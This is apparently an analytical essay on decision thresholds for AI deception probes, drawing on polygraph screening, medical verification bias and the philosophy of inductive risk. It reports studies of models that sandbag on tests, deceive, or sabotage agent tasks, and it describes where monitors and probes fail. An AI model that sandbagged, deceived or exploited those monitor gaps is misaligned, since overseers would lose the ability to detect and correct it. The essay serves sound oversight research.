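Let p be the probability that the model is deceptive. If the staff act against an honest model, for example by investigating it, they have acted needlessly, at a cost N. If they do nothing about a deceptive model, they have failed to act, at a cost F. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have cost. On average, acting costs (1 − p)N and doing nothing costs pF, so acting is cheaper when:

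pF > (1 − p)N

This rearranges to:

p > N / (N + F)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm on average than not acting. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if failing to act is nine times as bad as acting needlessly. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so the staff don't have to put a monetary value on either.

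Doctors use thresholds of this kind. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two of them for a doctor who can leave a patient untreated, order a test or treat at once. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without waiting above the upper one. She can therefore order a scan on a suspicion too weak to justify surgery while applying the same standard for what counts as a tumour to both decisions.

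### Three decisions with one probe

Suppose the developer has a rule that turns the scores from all the test conversations into a single verdict on the model, with the same error rates as the quiet probe described earlier, so it flags 30% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the prior probability of deception is 5%, it rises to 61% when the rule flags the model and falls to 3.6% when it doesn't.

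The staff are considering whether to investigate the model, withdraw it at once, or tell the public that it is honest. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Decision | Cost of taking it wrongly | Cost of wrongly not taking it | Probability of deception required | Justified after an alarm (61%)? | Justified after silence (3.6%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 10 | 100 | Above 9% | Yes | No |
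| Withdraw at once | 300 | 100 | Above 75% | No | No |
| Clear the model | 1,000 | 5 | Below 0.5% | No | No |

Failing to investigate or withdraw a deceptive model is assigned a loss of 100, because the developer still has other checks to run before release. Wrongly clearing it is assigned a loss of 1,000, because the developer then stops those checks. Every row uses the same formula, but clearance depends on the model being honest, so the probability of honesty must be above 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%.

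After an alarm, the staff should investigate. The investigation has a 39% chance of being needless, so its average cost is about 4, compared with 61 for ignoring the alarm. They shouldn't withdraw the model yet, because doing so at once would cost 116 on average. After silence, clearing the model would cost about 36 on average, and holding it back about 5. Silence changes none of the three decisions, because the prior of 5% was already too low for an investigation and too high for a clearance.

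The staff can also work backwards from the costs to the evidence they need about the probe. An alarm must have a likelihood ratio of at least:

(N / F) × (1 − prior) / prior

An investigation requires a likelihood ratio of at least 0.1 × 19, or 1.9, when the probe fires. An immediate withdrawal requires at least 3 × 19, or 57. A clearance requires a ratio of no more than 0.005 × 19, or 0.095, when the probe does not fire. If the staff know that the false-positive rate is 1%, the probe needs a sensitivity of about 2% to justify an investigation, 57% to justify a withdrawal and 91% to justify a clearance.

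These figures require very different amounts of testing. If the probe flags three out of ten known deceptive models, the staff can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above about 9%, which is more than enough for an investigation. To be equally confident that its sensitivity is above 91%, they would need at least 31 known deceptive models and no misses. In both cases, the known examples would have to resemble the model the staff are about to release.

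The same probe for the same property therefore has three validation standards. Even if the colleague is right that the probe's validity is a single fact, it doesn't follow that the standard must be the same for alarms and clearances.

Even a low probability of deception can justify an investigation. The hedging probe doesn't measure deception on Borsboom's definition, but the probability of deception after its alarm is 13.6%, which is high enough to investigate at these costs.

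### Why costs can't rescue an uninformative probe

Now suppose the probe flags 30% of deceptive models and 30% of honest ones. The probability of deception stays at 5% whether or not the probe flags a model, so the staff should act the same way in either case.

Changing the costs doesn't make the probe useful. If failing to investigate a deceptive model cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for an investigation would fall to about 1%, and the staff should investigate whether or not the probe fires, so they wouldn't need to run it. If they investigated only after an alarm, they would be leaving the decision to chance and would miss 70% of the deceptive models.

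A probe can change a decision only if the action threshold lies between the probability of deception without an alarm and the probability after one. For the quiet probe, that range is 3.6% to 61%, which includes the threshold for an investigation but not the other two. For an uninformative probe, the two probabilities are equal, so it cannot change any decision.

The staff member's argument about the consequences of error therefore assumes that the alarm carries some information, and the colleague can reasonably ask for evidence that it does. Serious consequences of failing to act can justify acting on weak evidence, but they aren't evidence themselves. A developer that says "we can't risk ignoring this" about an unvalidated probe has given a reason to investigate every model, whether or not the probe raises an alarm.

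### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the consequences of error should affect how scientists judge evidence. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) claims that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that the strength required depends on how morally serious a mistake would be.

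He compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People would rightly want to be much surer that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

If Rudner is right, premise 4 doesn't lead to a single bar, even if the bar is only for evidence of validity. "This probe measures deception" is a hypothesis too. The staff have to decide whether they have enough evidence to accept it, and they can reasonably require more evidence when a mistake would mean releasing a deceptive model than when it would mean wasting a week.

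Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concludes that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If she reports the probability, each can apply a different threshold to it.

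The colleague's argument is strongest here. She can say that researchers should establish what the probe's scores show and report it in the same terms to everyone. Managers can then weigh the consequences of errors, but they shouldn't call the result a validation standard. On this view, the staff member has confused a fact about the probe with a policy for acting on its scores, and "validated for raising alarms" is a misleading name for the policy.

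Jeffrey's position doesn't support the colleague's wish for a single pass mark, however, because declaring a probe "valid" or "not valid" for all purposes is the kind of once-and-for-all acceptance he rejects. He also rejects always using the strictest standard that anyone might need, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. A developer that held alarms to the standard for clearances would ignore a 61% chance of deception, even though investigating would be only a tenth as bad as the mistake it might prevent. The colleague can still demand one honest report that describes the probe the same way to people who want alarms and people who want clearances.

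Reporting the probability that a model is lying requires a prior and the probe's error rates on that model. Jeffrey admits that his proposal to report probabilities requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that such a theory would be hard to use even if it existed. The practical difficulty is severe for deception probes because nobody has a representative sample of a new model's lies.

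A rough range for an error rate may still be enough to act on. Suppose the staff are confident that the false-positive rate is 1% but can say only that the sensitivity is between 5% and 60%. The probability of deception is then between 21% and 76% after an alarm, which justifies an investigation across the whole range. Without an alarm, it is between 2.1% and 4.8%, which is too high for a clearance anywhere in the range. Only the decision to withdraw the model depends on where in the range the true sensitivity lies. Researchers who follow Jeffrey can therefore support some decisions without exact error rates, but they need grounds for the ends of the range, because if the sensitivity could be as low as 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, an alarm might provide no evidence of deception.

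Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement about whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. His reply seems right for someone who only has to state how confident she is, but less convincing for a research team that has to publish one sensitivity figure after making dozens of choices about what to count.

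"Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's name for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. The people who later use the findings never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences of error themselves.

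Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. American regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists have examined the same liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, a panel of seven experts, assembled at the paper industry's request, disagreed so often that it settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. Wrongly calling slides harmless may expose the public to too much dioxin, while wrongly calling them cancerous may make industry pay for needless regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxin wouldn't fully solve the problem, because liver damage from the higher doses was visible on the slides.

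Researchers who test deception probes face the same choice when they label replies. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, 50 are clearly deceptive, 940 clearly honest and 10 borderline. The probe flags 46 of the deceptive replies, 9 of the honest ones and 4 of the borderline ones.

| | Borderline replies count as honest | Borderline replies count as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 83% |
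| False-positive rate | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Ratio for an alarm | 67 | 87 |
| Ratio for silence | 0.08 | 0.17 |

If these rates carried over to verdicts on whole models, the probe would be good enough to clear a model under the first labelling, where its ratio for silence is below 0.095, but not under the second. Whether it can clear a model therefore depends on ten doubtful labels. An alarm would justify an investigation under either labelling.

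Jeffrey's defenders could ask the researchers to publish both columns. That would be easy here, but harder if the team had also made debatable choices about which prompts to use, which tokens to average and which replies to discard, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policy makers, as the staff in the running case do.

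Douglas, following Hempel, says that value judgements are never evidence for or against a hypothesis. They can help a scientist decide how to handle a borderline slide, where some error is unavoidable, but wanting a slide to be harmless is no reason to see it as harmless. Similarly, the harm that could result from missing a deceptive model may justify a low threshold for the probe, but it doesn't make the probe more accurate.

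All three philosophers agree that the evidence needed for an action depends on how serious a mistake would be. They disagree about whether the scientist should take that into account or leave it to someone else. Neither answer supports premise 4 in the form the objection needs, though Jeffrey's would justify the colleague in keeping the report on the probe separate from the decision to use it.

### The polygraph with two cut-offs

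The polygraph is a hard case for this reply, because officials wanted to use it even though its validity was in dispute. The National Research Council considered how it would perform in screening 10,000 hypothetical government employees, including 10 spies, assuming an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. It compared a "suspicious" cut-off with a "friendly" one. The last two rows below follow from the Council's figures.

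| | Suspicious cut-off | Friendly cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Probability that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Probability that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the suspicious cut-off, an agency would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy who failed the test. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least 200 times as bad as investigating a loyal employee. The friendly cut-off reduces that number to about 20, but most spies pass. Passing at this cut-off is almost no reassurance, as it lowers the probability that someone is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

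The National Research Council called this an unacceptable choice for the Department of Energy and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. If an agency used it anyway, the Council said, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should never be the basis for action against the employee. The Council also, in effect, warned against relying on a passed test.

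After talking to officials in several agencies, the National Research Council believed that many of them considered anyone who passed a polygraph test to be "cleared". At the Department of Defense, only 290 of 8,784 examinations, about 3%, produced a significant response or substantive information, which suggested a lenient cut-off. The Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, could easily have passed several tests of the kind the FBI was using.

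The National Research Council reached these conclusions without the known error rates that Jeffrey's approach seems to require. It found no serious attempt to establish the polygraph's construct validity, and it said that the evidence didn't allow a precise estimate of accuracy. It therefore assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was generous because the median it reported for laboratory studies was 0.86 and it expected worse in real screening. If screening looks bad at 0.90, it will look worse at the true figure. This kind of argument can only count against relying on a test. To justify a use, an agency would need a figure that the true accuracy is unlikely to fall below.

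A failed polygraph test can be much stronger evidence of deception in criminal investigations, where examiners usually test people who are already suspects, than in screening. The National Research Council considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a cut-off that caught half of all liars. Someone who failed would have an 81% chance of being deceptive if half the people tested were lying, but only a 0.4% chance if 1 in 1,000 were. The Council said that each application needs its own evaluation, and that anyone who thinks the polygraph works well enough for criminal cases shouldn't assume that this justifies screening.

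The Council's work also offers the colleague support. The Council doubted that accuracy carries over from one use to the other, because screeners have to ask vague questions about unknown misdeeds while detectives can ask about a particular crime. The two uses therefore differ partly in how well the test works, and not only in priors or the consequences of error. The Council also distinguished usefulness from validity. Polygraph tests may deter spies and draw out confessions, but the Council had no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. A probe might likewise make a developer's staff more careful without detecting anything, and this wouldn't be evidence that its alarms are correct.

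### When false alarms are expensive

A false alarm can do much more harm than the staff member assumed, as the use of polygraphs shows. The Webster Commission, which reviewed security at the FBI, found that the CIA had once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The National Research Council recounts that the officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and that morale suffered badly. An agency can also lose experts it can't easily replace, which itself harms national security.

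The harm from an error varies even when the test and the property stay the same. The National Research Council judged that a false alarm does much less harm when the person is applying for a job than when she already has one, because an employee has learned skills that a replacement would lack. An agency could therefore reasonably set its cut-off to flag applicants more readily than employees. After the Council published its findings, the Department of Energy cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't by itself make any one alarm more likely to be true.

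An investigation might take the developer's best researchers away from other safety work or delay a model that fixes a dangerous fault in the current one. If a needless investigation cost 200 instead of 10, the threshold for investigating would rise from 9% to 67%, and an alarm from the quiet probe would no longer be enough to justify one.

A low prior can make the bar for alarms higher than the bar for clearances. Suppose the staff have good reason to put the probability of deception at 0.1% before they run the probe, and the costs are those in the first table. An alarm then needs a likelihood ratio of about 100 to justify an investigation. A clearance needs no evidence from the probe, because 0.1% is already below the 0.5% threshold for clearance. The staff member's argument therefore supports different bars for different uses, but it doesn't guarantee that the bar for alarms will be lower.

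It also leaves open who should set the costs. The National Research Council advised against an overall numerical calculation for polygraph screening because the data were weak and reasonable people could disagree about, for example, how much staff morale at the national laboratories matters compared with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It thought elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs. It also said a formal analysis should count costs to society as a whole, not just to one agency.

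That advice matters for the developer, which bears most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a deceptive model. Suppose a wrongful release would cause total losses of 1,000, including 50 for the developer. If the developer counts only its own losses, it can clear the model at any probability of deception below 5/55, or about 9%. If the probe didn't flag the model, the probability would be 3.6%, which is low enough. But the prior of 5% is also below the threshold, so the developer could clear the model without running the probe.

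## Why it matters that alarms are followed up

The staff member also wants two bars because people investigate alarms but tend to stop looking after a clearance. An alarm can therefore rest on less evidence at first, because the follow-up will add more. How much it adds depends on the alarm and the follow-up test, and the staff can work this out.

### Testing an alarm again

The quiet probe described earlier raised 245 alarms on 10,000 replies, 150 of them correct, so the probability of deception after an alarm was 61%. Suppose the staff give each flagged reply a follow-up test that detects 80% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, for a positive result and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for a negative one. The odds of deception after the alarm are 150 to 95, which gives:

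positive follow-up: 150/95 × 8 ≈ 12.6, a probability of 93%

negative follow-up: 150/95 × 0.22 ≈ 0.35, a probability of 26%

If the same rates held for verdicts on whole models, a positive follow-up would justify withdrawing the model at the costs assumed earlier, though the alarm alone did not. A negative follow-up wouldn't show that the alarm was false, because the probability of deception would still be 26%, about five times what it was before anyone ran the probe. The staff should therefore keep investigating. They would need two negative results from independent tests of this quality to bring the probability below the 9% threshold for an investigation, and four to bring it below the 0.5% threshold for a clearance.

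The follow-up test finds 120 deceptive replies among the 245 that the probe flagged. If the staff had picked 245 replies at random from the full set, where 5% are deceptive, the test would have found about 10. It would also find about 10 among 245 replies flagged by an uninformative probe, so the colleague is right that following up can't make a worthless alarm useful.

*Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses the use of language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, gives the general rule that the likelihood ratios of two tests multiply if their errors are independent given the truth. Here the combined ratio is 30 × 8, or 240. The sensitivities also multiply if a case counts only when both tests flag it, so the quiet probe catches 30% of deceptive replies, but the probe and the follow-up together confirm only 24%. Following up makes the confirmed alarms much more trustworthy,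 but a developer that counts only those alarms misses slightly more deception than before.

### When both tests make the same mistake

Now suppose that all 95 of the quiet probe's false alarms were sarcastic replies, and that the follow-up is a second probe trained on similar examples. The second probe still detects 80% of deceptive replies and flags 10% of honest replies overall, but it flags 80% of those 95 sarcastic replies.

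| | Independent follow-up | Follow-up that shares the confound |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies it flags, out of 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Honest replies it flags, out of 95 | About 10 | 76 |
| Probability of deception if positive | 93% | 61% |
| Probability of deception if negative | 26% | 61% |

With the shared confound, the probability stays at 61% whatever the follow-up shows. The follow-up's published error rates are the same in both columns, so the staff couldn't discover the problem from them. They would have to look at how the follow-up behaves on the honest replies that the probe flagged.

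Even partial overlap between the probe and the follow-up makes the follow-up less informative. If the follow-up repeats the probe's verdict half of the time and judges independently otherwise, a positive result raises the probability from 61% to only 72%. *Agentic Security* warns that two judges from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, even when given different prompts. Similarly, *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that when two radiologists read images of the same patients from the same device, their readings should be highly correlated.

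Jayabahu's game, in which a model tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, suggests how this could happen with probes. The probes trained only on conversations with allies read the true bit in the middle layers but inverted it in later layers. Two inverted probes from later layers could therefore agree and both be wrong. A probe from a middle layer might expose the mistake, but only if the staff had a reason to trust it over the other two.

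### What a follow-up has to be like

The staff member's reply works only if someone carries out the follow-up, the follow-up does not rely on the same assumptions as the probe, and it can show that an alarm was false. An interrogation that treats a confession as proof of deception and a denial as another lie cannot show this, however many questions the staff ask.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well investigators can find models that sandbag, meaning that they conceal an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits. A second team, which wasn't told which models sandbagged, had 160 person-hours to identify them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes like Apollo's.

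The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models. The only model they declared fit for deployment was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Their probes had given Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and the investigators noticed this but didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

This gives the staff member some support. The investigators did roughly what her colleague recommends when they set aside an alarm from a probe they hadn't properly validated, and the alarm was correct. But they had reason to distrust the probes, which also fired on two of the harmless habits, double negatives and repeated answer options. The investigators noticed this but couldn't separate those effects from any underlying sign of deception.

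The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a task and looked for a jump in its score, because they expected a model that had been holding back to improve more than one doing its best. This test relies on performance, so a double negative can't trigger it directly. Their confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, while for Maple, a harmless model, it fell from 91% to 49%. The further work corrected a false clearance and weakened a false alarm. The investigators could correct the clearance only because the rules of the exercise kept the inquiry open after they had declared Cedar fit to deploy.

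Follow-up worked less well for two other models. One harmless model gained 10 percentage points on a science test after the training, so the investigators still suspected it of sandbagging. They had no time to train another harmless model, and their confidence stayed at 95%. The second sandbagger, Oak, underperformed on one kind of task, but they had no time to run the training test on that task. Their confidence that Oak was sandbagging dropped from 93% to 49%, so incomplete follow-up made them doubt a correct alarm. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

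Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence because the scoring rules rewarded it. But the exercise shows that a promise to follow up does little good if the investigators run out of time before the test that matters.

### What nobody learns from checking only alarms

When the staff investigate an alarm and reach a reliable answer, they also learn whether the probe was right. If they never investigate cases where it raised no alarm, they learn nothing about what it missed.

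Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. A standard example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose reading is above some level, so they know little about cancer in the rest. Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented case in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Seventy-five of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

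Among only the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had biopsies, and those found 5 cases, so the scan probably missed about 50 cases, not 5. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 had biopsies, which found 50 cases, so the scan probably caught about 67. Its sensitivity is therefore closer to 67 out of 117, or 57%.

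One or two cases can change the corrected estimate substantially. If those 40 biopsies had found two missed cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one missed case it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% of the results, mostly those with high readings. The test's true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as a fully verified one with 98% fewer patients.

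If the staff check only the replies that raise an alarm, they have no estimate of the probe's sensitivity to correct. If they confirm 150 alarms and never examine the 9,755 replies on which the probe was silent, the sensitivity could be 100% (no missed cases), 30% (350 missed cases) or 10% (1,350 missed cases). Using the probe ten times as much would give them a very good estimate of how often its alarms are right, but they still wouldn't know what share of cases it misses.

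This may be the best argument for holding alarms and clearances to different standards of evidence. A developer can start with modest evidence for a probe's alarms and add to it by using the probe and recording what each investigation finds. False clearances don't show up in those records, so the evidence for clearances has to come from somewhere other than routine use.

*AgentDecept* could count its probes' misses because it had a label for every run, flagged or not. Its combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% false-positive setting. A team that reviewed only the flagged runs would have missed the other 64%. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reports a worse case. In the layers where a probe for hostile intent flagged a knowingly deceptive model 96% of the time, it flagged an honest model 33% of the time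 and a hostile model that had learned to justify its hostility 21% of the time. Investigators who followed up that probe's flags would have examined the honest model more often than the self-justifying one.

Researchers can easily introduce verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this bias in 54% of them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* reports that in two studies of how well police officers recognise drug use, researchers ran laboratory tests only on people who had failed the officers' assessment.

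Checking silences by an easier method than alarms also distorts the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a trial of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers inferred that there was no clot because no evidence of one appeared later. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look better than it is, both at finding clots and at ruling them out. A developer would make the same mistake by investigating every alarm for a week and taking a lack of user complaints as proof that the silences were correct.

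The remedy is to check a random sample of the replies that the probe did not flag. If the staff examined about 600 of these and found no deception, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of unflagged replies were deceptive, provided their examination would have caught it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a system that partly does this. It sends the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median to a classifier that uses more compute, so some unflagged cases get a second look. But the lowest-scoring cases never do, and these would include any deception that leaves the probe's score low.

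### The exchange over Greenblatt's essay

In the 2025 Redwood Research essay mentioned earlier, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone will persuade people to take strong action. But he thinks internal methods could still help researchers find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, or decide whether a model that spoiled some safety research did so on purpose.

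A commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought its argument didn't apply to a good probe. The commenter wrote that if a probe for deceptive reasoning works well enough, researchers can investigate when it fires and either find evidence that others can follow or learn that the alarm was false.

The two partly agree, since Greenblatt also lists finding behavioural evidence as a use. They differ over how often investigating an alarm would produce that evidence. One of Greenblatt's cases is an action whose harm is so subtle or complex that people can't see it even after someone explains it. No investigation of an alarm about such an action would produce evidence most people could judge for themselves.

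We can say "works well enough" without assuming much about validity, though the colleague might object that the phrase seems to assume what she is asking about. Following up the quiet probe's alarms finds twelve times as much deception as following up replies at random, whether or not the probe measures deception.

Another commenter pointed out that doctors sometimes act on a recording of a patient's brain activity when the patient has no outward symptoms, because earlier cases have linked the pattern to illness. Answering a similar point, Greenblatt agreed that people would find later internal evidence more convincing if some misalignment had first been exposed by behaviour and internal methods had picked it up without known false positives. He suspected the difference would be small unless this happened many times with models in real use. Such a record would build confidence in alarms,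 but it would provide little evidence about cases where no alarm was raised, just as the PSA test's record provides little evidence about men who never had a biopsy.

### The cost of following up

Following up alarms takes attention the developer may not have, as the colleague can point out, but some of the work can be automated at little expense. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work on detecting misuse in which a probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. The combination performed nearly as well as the language model alone and cost little more to run than the probe.

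However, an automatic check that reads only the text may miss alarms that are correct. *Telling FIBS* compared probes with a language model monitor on AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the monitor did. A developer who dropped every alarm that such a monitor failed to confirm would lose some of the probe's advantage.

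Human investigation takes far more time, as the 240 person-hours spent on five models in the sandbagging exercise suggest. If the staff can investigate 100 alarms and the probe raises 245, 145 get no follow-up, and the reply doesn't cover those. The developer can't reasonably justify a low threshold by appealing to investigations it doesn't have the staff to carry out. It can raise the threshold until it can investigate every alarm, or investigate a random sample.

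### Searching until something turns up

An investigation can also produce a false positive. Greenblatt warns that researchers might get any model to look misaligned if they search hard enough for inputs that produce bad behaviour.

Suppose the staff run ten independent versions of the follow-up test on a flagged case, each with a 10% false-positive rate, and announce that they have confirmed the alarm if any version comes out positive. They will then "confirm" 65% of honest cases and almost all deceptive ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and a confirmation raises the probability of deception from 61% to 71%. A positive result on a single test, chosen beforehand, would have raised it to 93%.

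The staff have discarded most of the information in the ten tests by reporting only whether any was positive. A deceptive case would produce about eight positives and an honest one about one. The staff can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many tests to run and reporting every result. They can also run the same search on a model they believe to be honest, to see how deceptive it can be made to look.

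Even having a harmless model for comparison may not be enough. The investigators in the sandbagging exercise had one, and one of the five models under suspicion was a copy of it, padded with extra layers that did nothing. They still found the copy's behaviour suspicious, because they had expected it to be more capable than the original and its ordinary failures looked deliberate. They had also hoped that certain prompts would raise sandbaggers' scores more than those of harmless models. But irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the harmless models' scores just as much, and different harmless models responded to different prompts.

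### Alarms about hidden thoughts

Some alarms are about a thought that may never affect what the model does, such as an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The colleague can ask what a follow-up would look for in these cases.

Researchers can sometimes establish what a model was thinking without relying on the probe. In one experiment, *Telling FIBS* asked models exam questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to change their answers. When a model gave in, the researchers could compare its new answer with the belief it had stated earlier. The probe's scores separated the cases almost perfectly in the medium-sized and larger models of one family. But this check works only if the model answers honestly before the pressure starts, and a model that has hidden a goal since training would have no such honest starting point.

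Researchers can also look for a cause of the thought or for another effect of it. For example, when Anthropic's text readings of activations suggested that the training data contained untranslated answers, Anthropic searched for them and found them. The search was a real test because it could have found none.

For other alarms, nobody can name a result that would count against them. The staff might reread a flagged passage, ask the model about it, and run a similar probe, but the probability of deception would still be 61%, or whatever the first alarm justified. If 61% is enough for the action they have in mind, they can take it, but they can't use the follow-up to justify having accepted a weaker probe.

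### Where the validity question comes back

The follow-up test must also be valid, and the colleague can question it just as she questioned the probe. Sometimes her question is easy to answer. If an alarm leads the staff to a file that the model altered and then denied altering, they can open the file and check. It then hardly matters whether the probe was measuring deception, falsehood or hedging, because the case against the model no longer depends on the probe. The reply works best in cases like this, where the probe needs only enough validation to justify the search.

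If the staff follow up an alarm with another internal method, they have to show that it doesn't share the first method's confounds. To do that, they need to know something about what each method responds to, which is the question they hoped to put off. This question may be easier to answer for two methods that work in different ways than for two probes trained on the same pairs of instructions, but following up alarms won't answer it on its own.

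The same is true when the staff intend to act before the follow-up is finished. If the developer withdraws a model on the day the probe fires and investigates afterwards, a false alarm leaves users without the model until the investigation is finished. The evidence for the alarm therefore has to be good enough to justify a withdrawal, however thorough the later investigation is.

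## Whether separate bars hide a validity gap in developers' commitments

The colleague ends her objection by claiming that a developer that accepts weaker evidence for its probe's alarms than for its clearances is hiding the fact that nobody has shown what the probe measures. The rates and consequences of errors don't fully answer her, because her charge is about how companies behave. A developer could calculate both correctly in private and still mislead the public about its probe.

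*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) offers a standard for judging the charge. It proposes that institutions that use AI to make important claims about people prepare a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim. The institution would have to support the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge it. In one of the paper's examples, an employer's model accurately predicts how long staff will stay. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to automatically reject applicants who get one. An assessor should make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because a prediction of how long someone will stay is not a measure of character.

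The duty to limit reliance carries over easily to interpretability, even though the proposal doesn't concern it and a language model, unlike a job applicant, has no right of reply. The duty applies because the public can't inspect a new model and has to depend on its developer's claims. By this standard, a developer hides a validity gap when it lets people rely on a probe for more than the evidence supports.

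### A name that claims too much

The developer in the running case calls its program a deception probe. If the staff have shown only that it flags falsehoods, most people who hear the name will assume they have shown that it detects deception. A low bar for alarms can make this worse, because the probe gets its name when there is the least evidence for it, and nobody has much reason to change the name later. A board member may then read "deception probe: no alarms" in a release summary without opening the appendix that explains what the probe can't detect.

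Mukundan and colleagues would count the name on the summary as a claim that needs support, because they include claims that an institution conveys through its interfaces and decision-making habits. They also warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do.

Methods that break a model's activations down into many simpler features and label each with a concept can have the same problem as probes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a feature may fail to fire on some examples of the concept it supposedly represents, and recommends checking its recall, another word for sensitivity. Without this check, a feature labelled "deception" might still be reliable when it fires, but its label would also encourage people to assume there is no deception when it doesn't.

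However a developer sets its bars, the remedy is to give the probe a more modest name. A single high bar wouldn't prevent the mistake, because a developer could test a probe thoroughly on lies and still call it a deception probe. In August 2026, OpenAI described probes of its own as "activation classifiers" that pass on "potential concerns". Neither phrase implies that anyone has shown the classifiers detect deception.

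### How silence becomes a clearance

A developer's commitment usually covers what happens when a probe fires but not what to conclude when it doesn't, so people draw their own conclusions. Suppose the probe runs for a year without firing. The staff report that it raised no alarm. A manager shortens this to "we found no signs of deception", and the press office writes that monitoring has shown the model to be honest. The developer has now publicly cleared the model, although no one validated the probe for that use or decided to lower the standard for clearing models. Officials did much the same with the polygraph when they treated everyone who passed as cleared.

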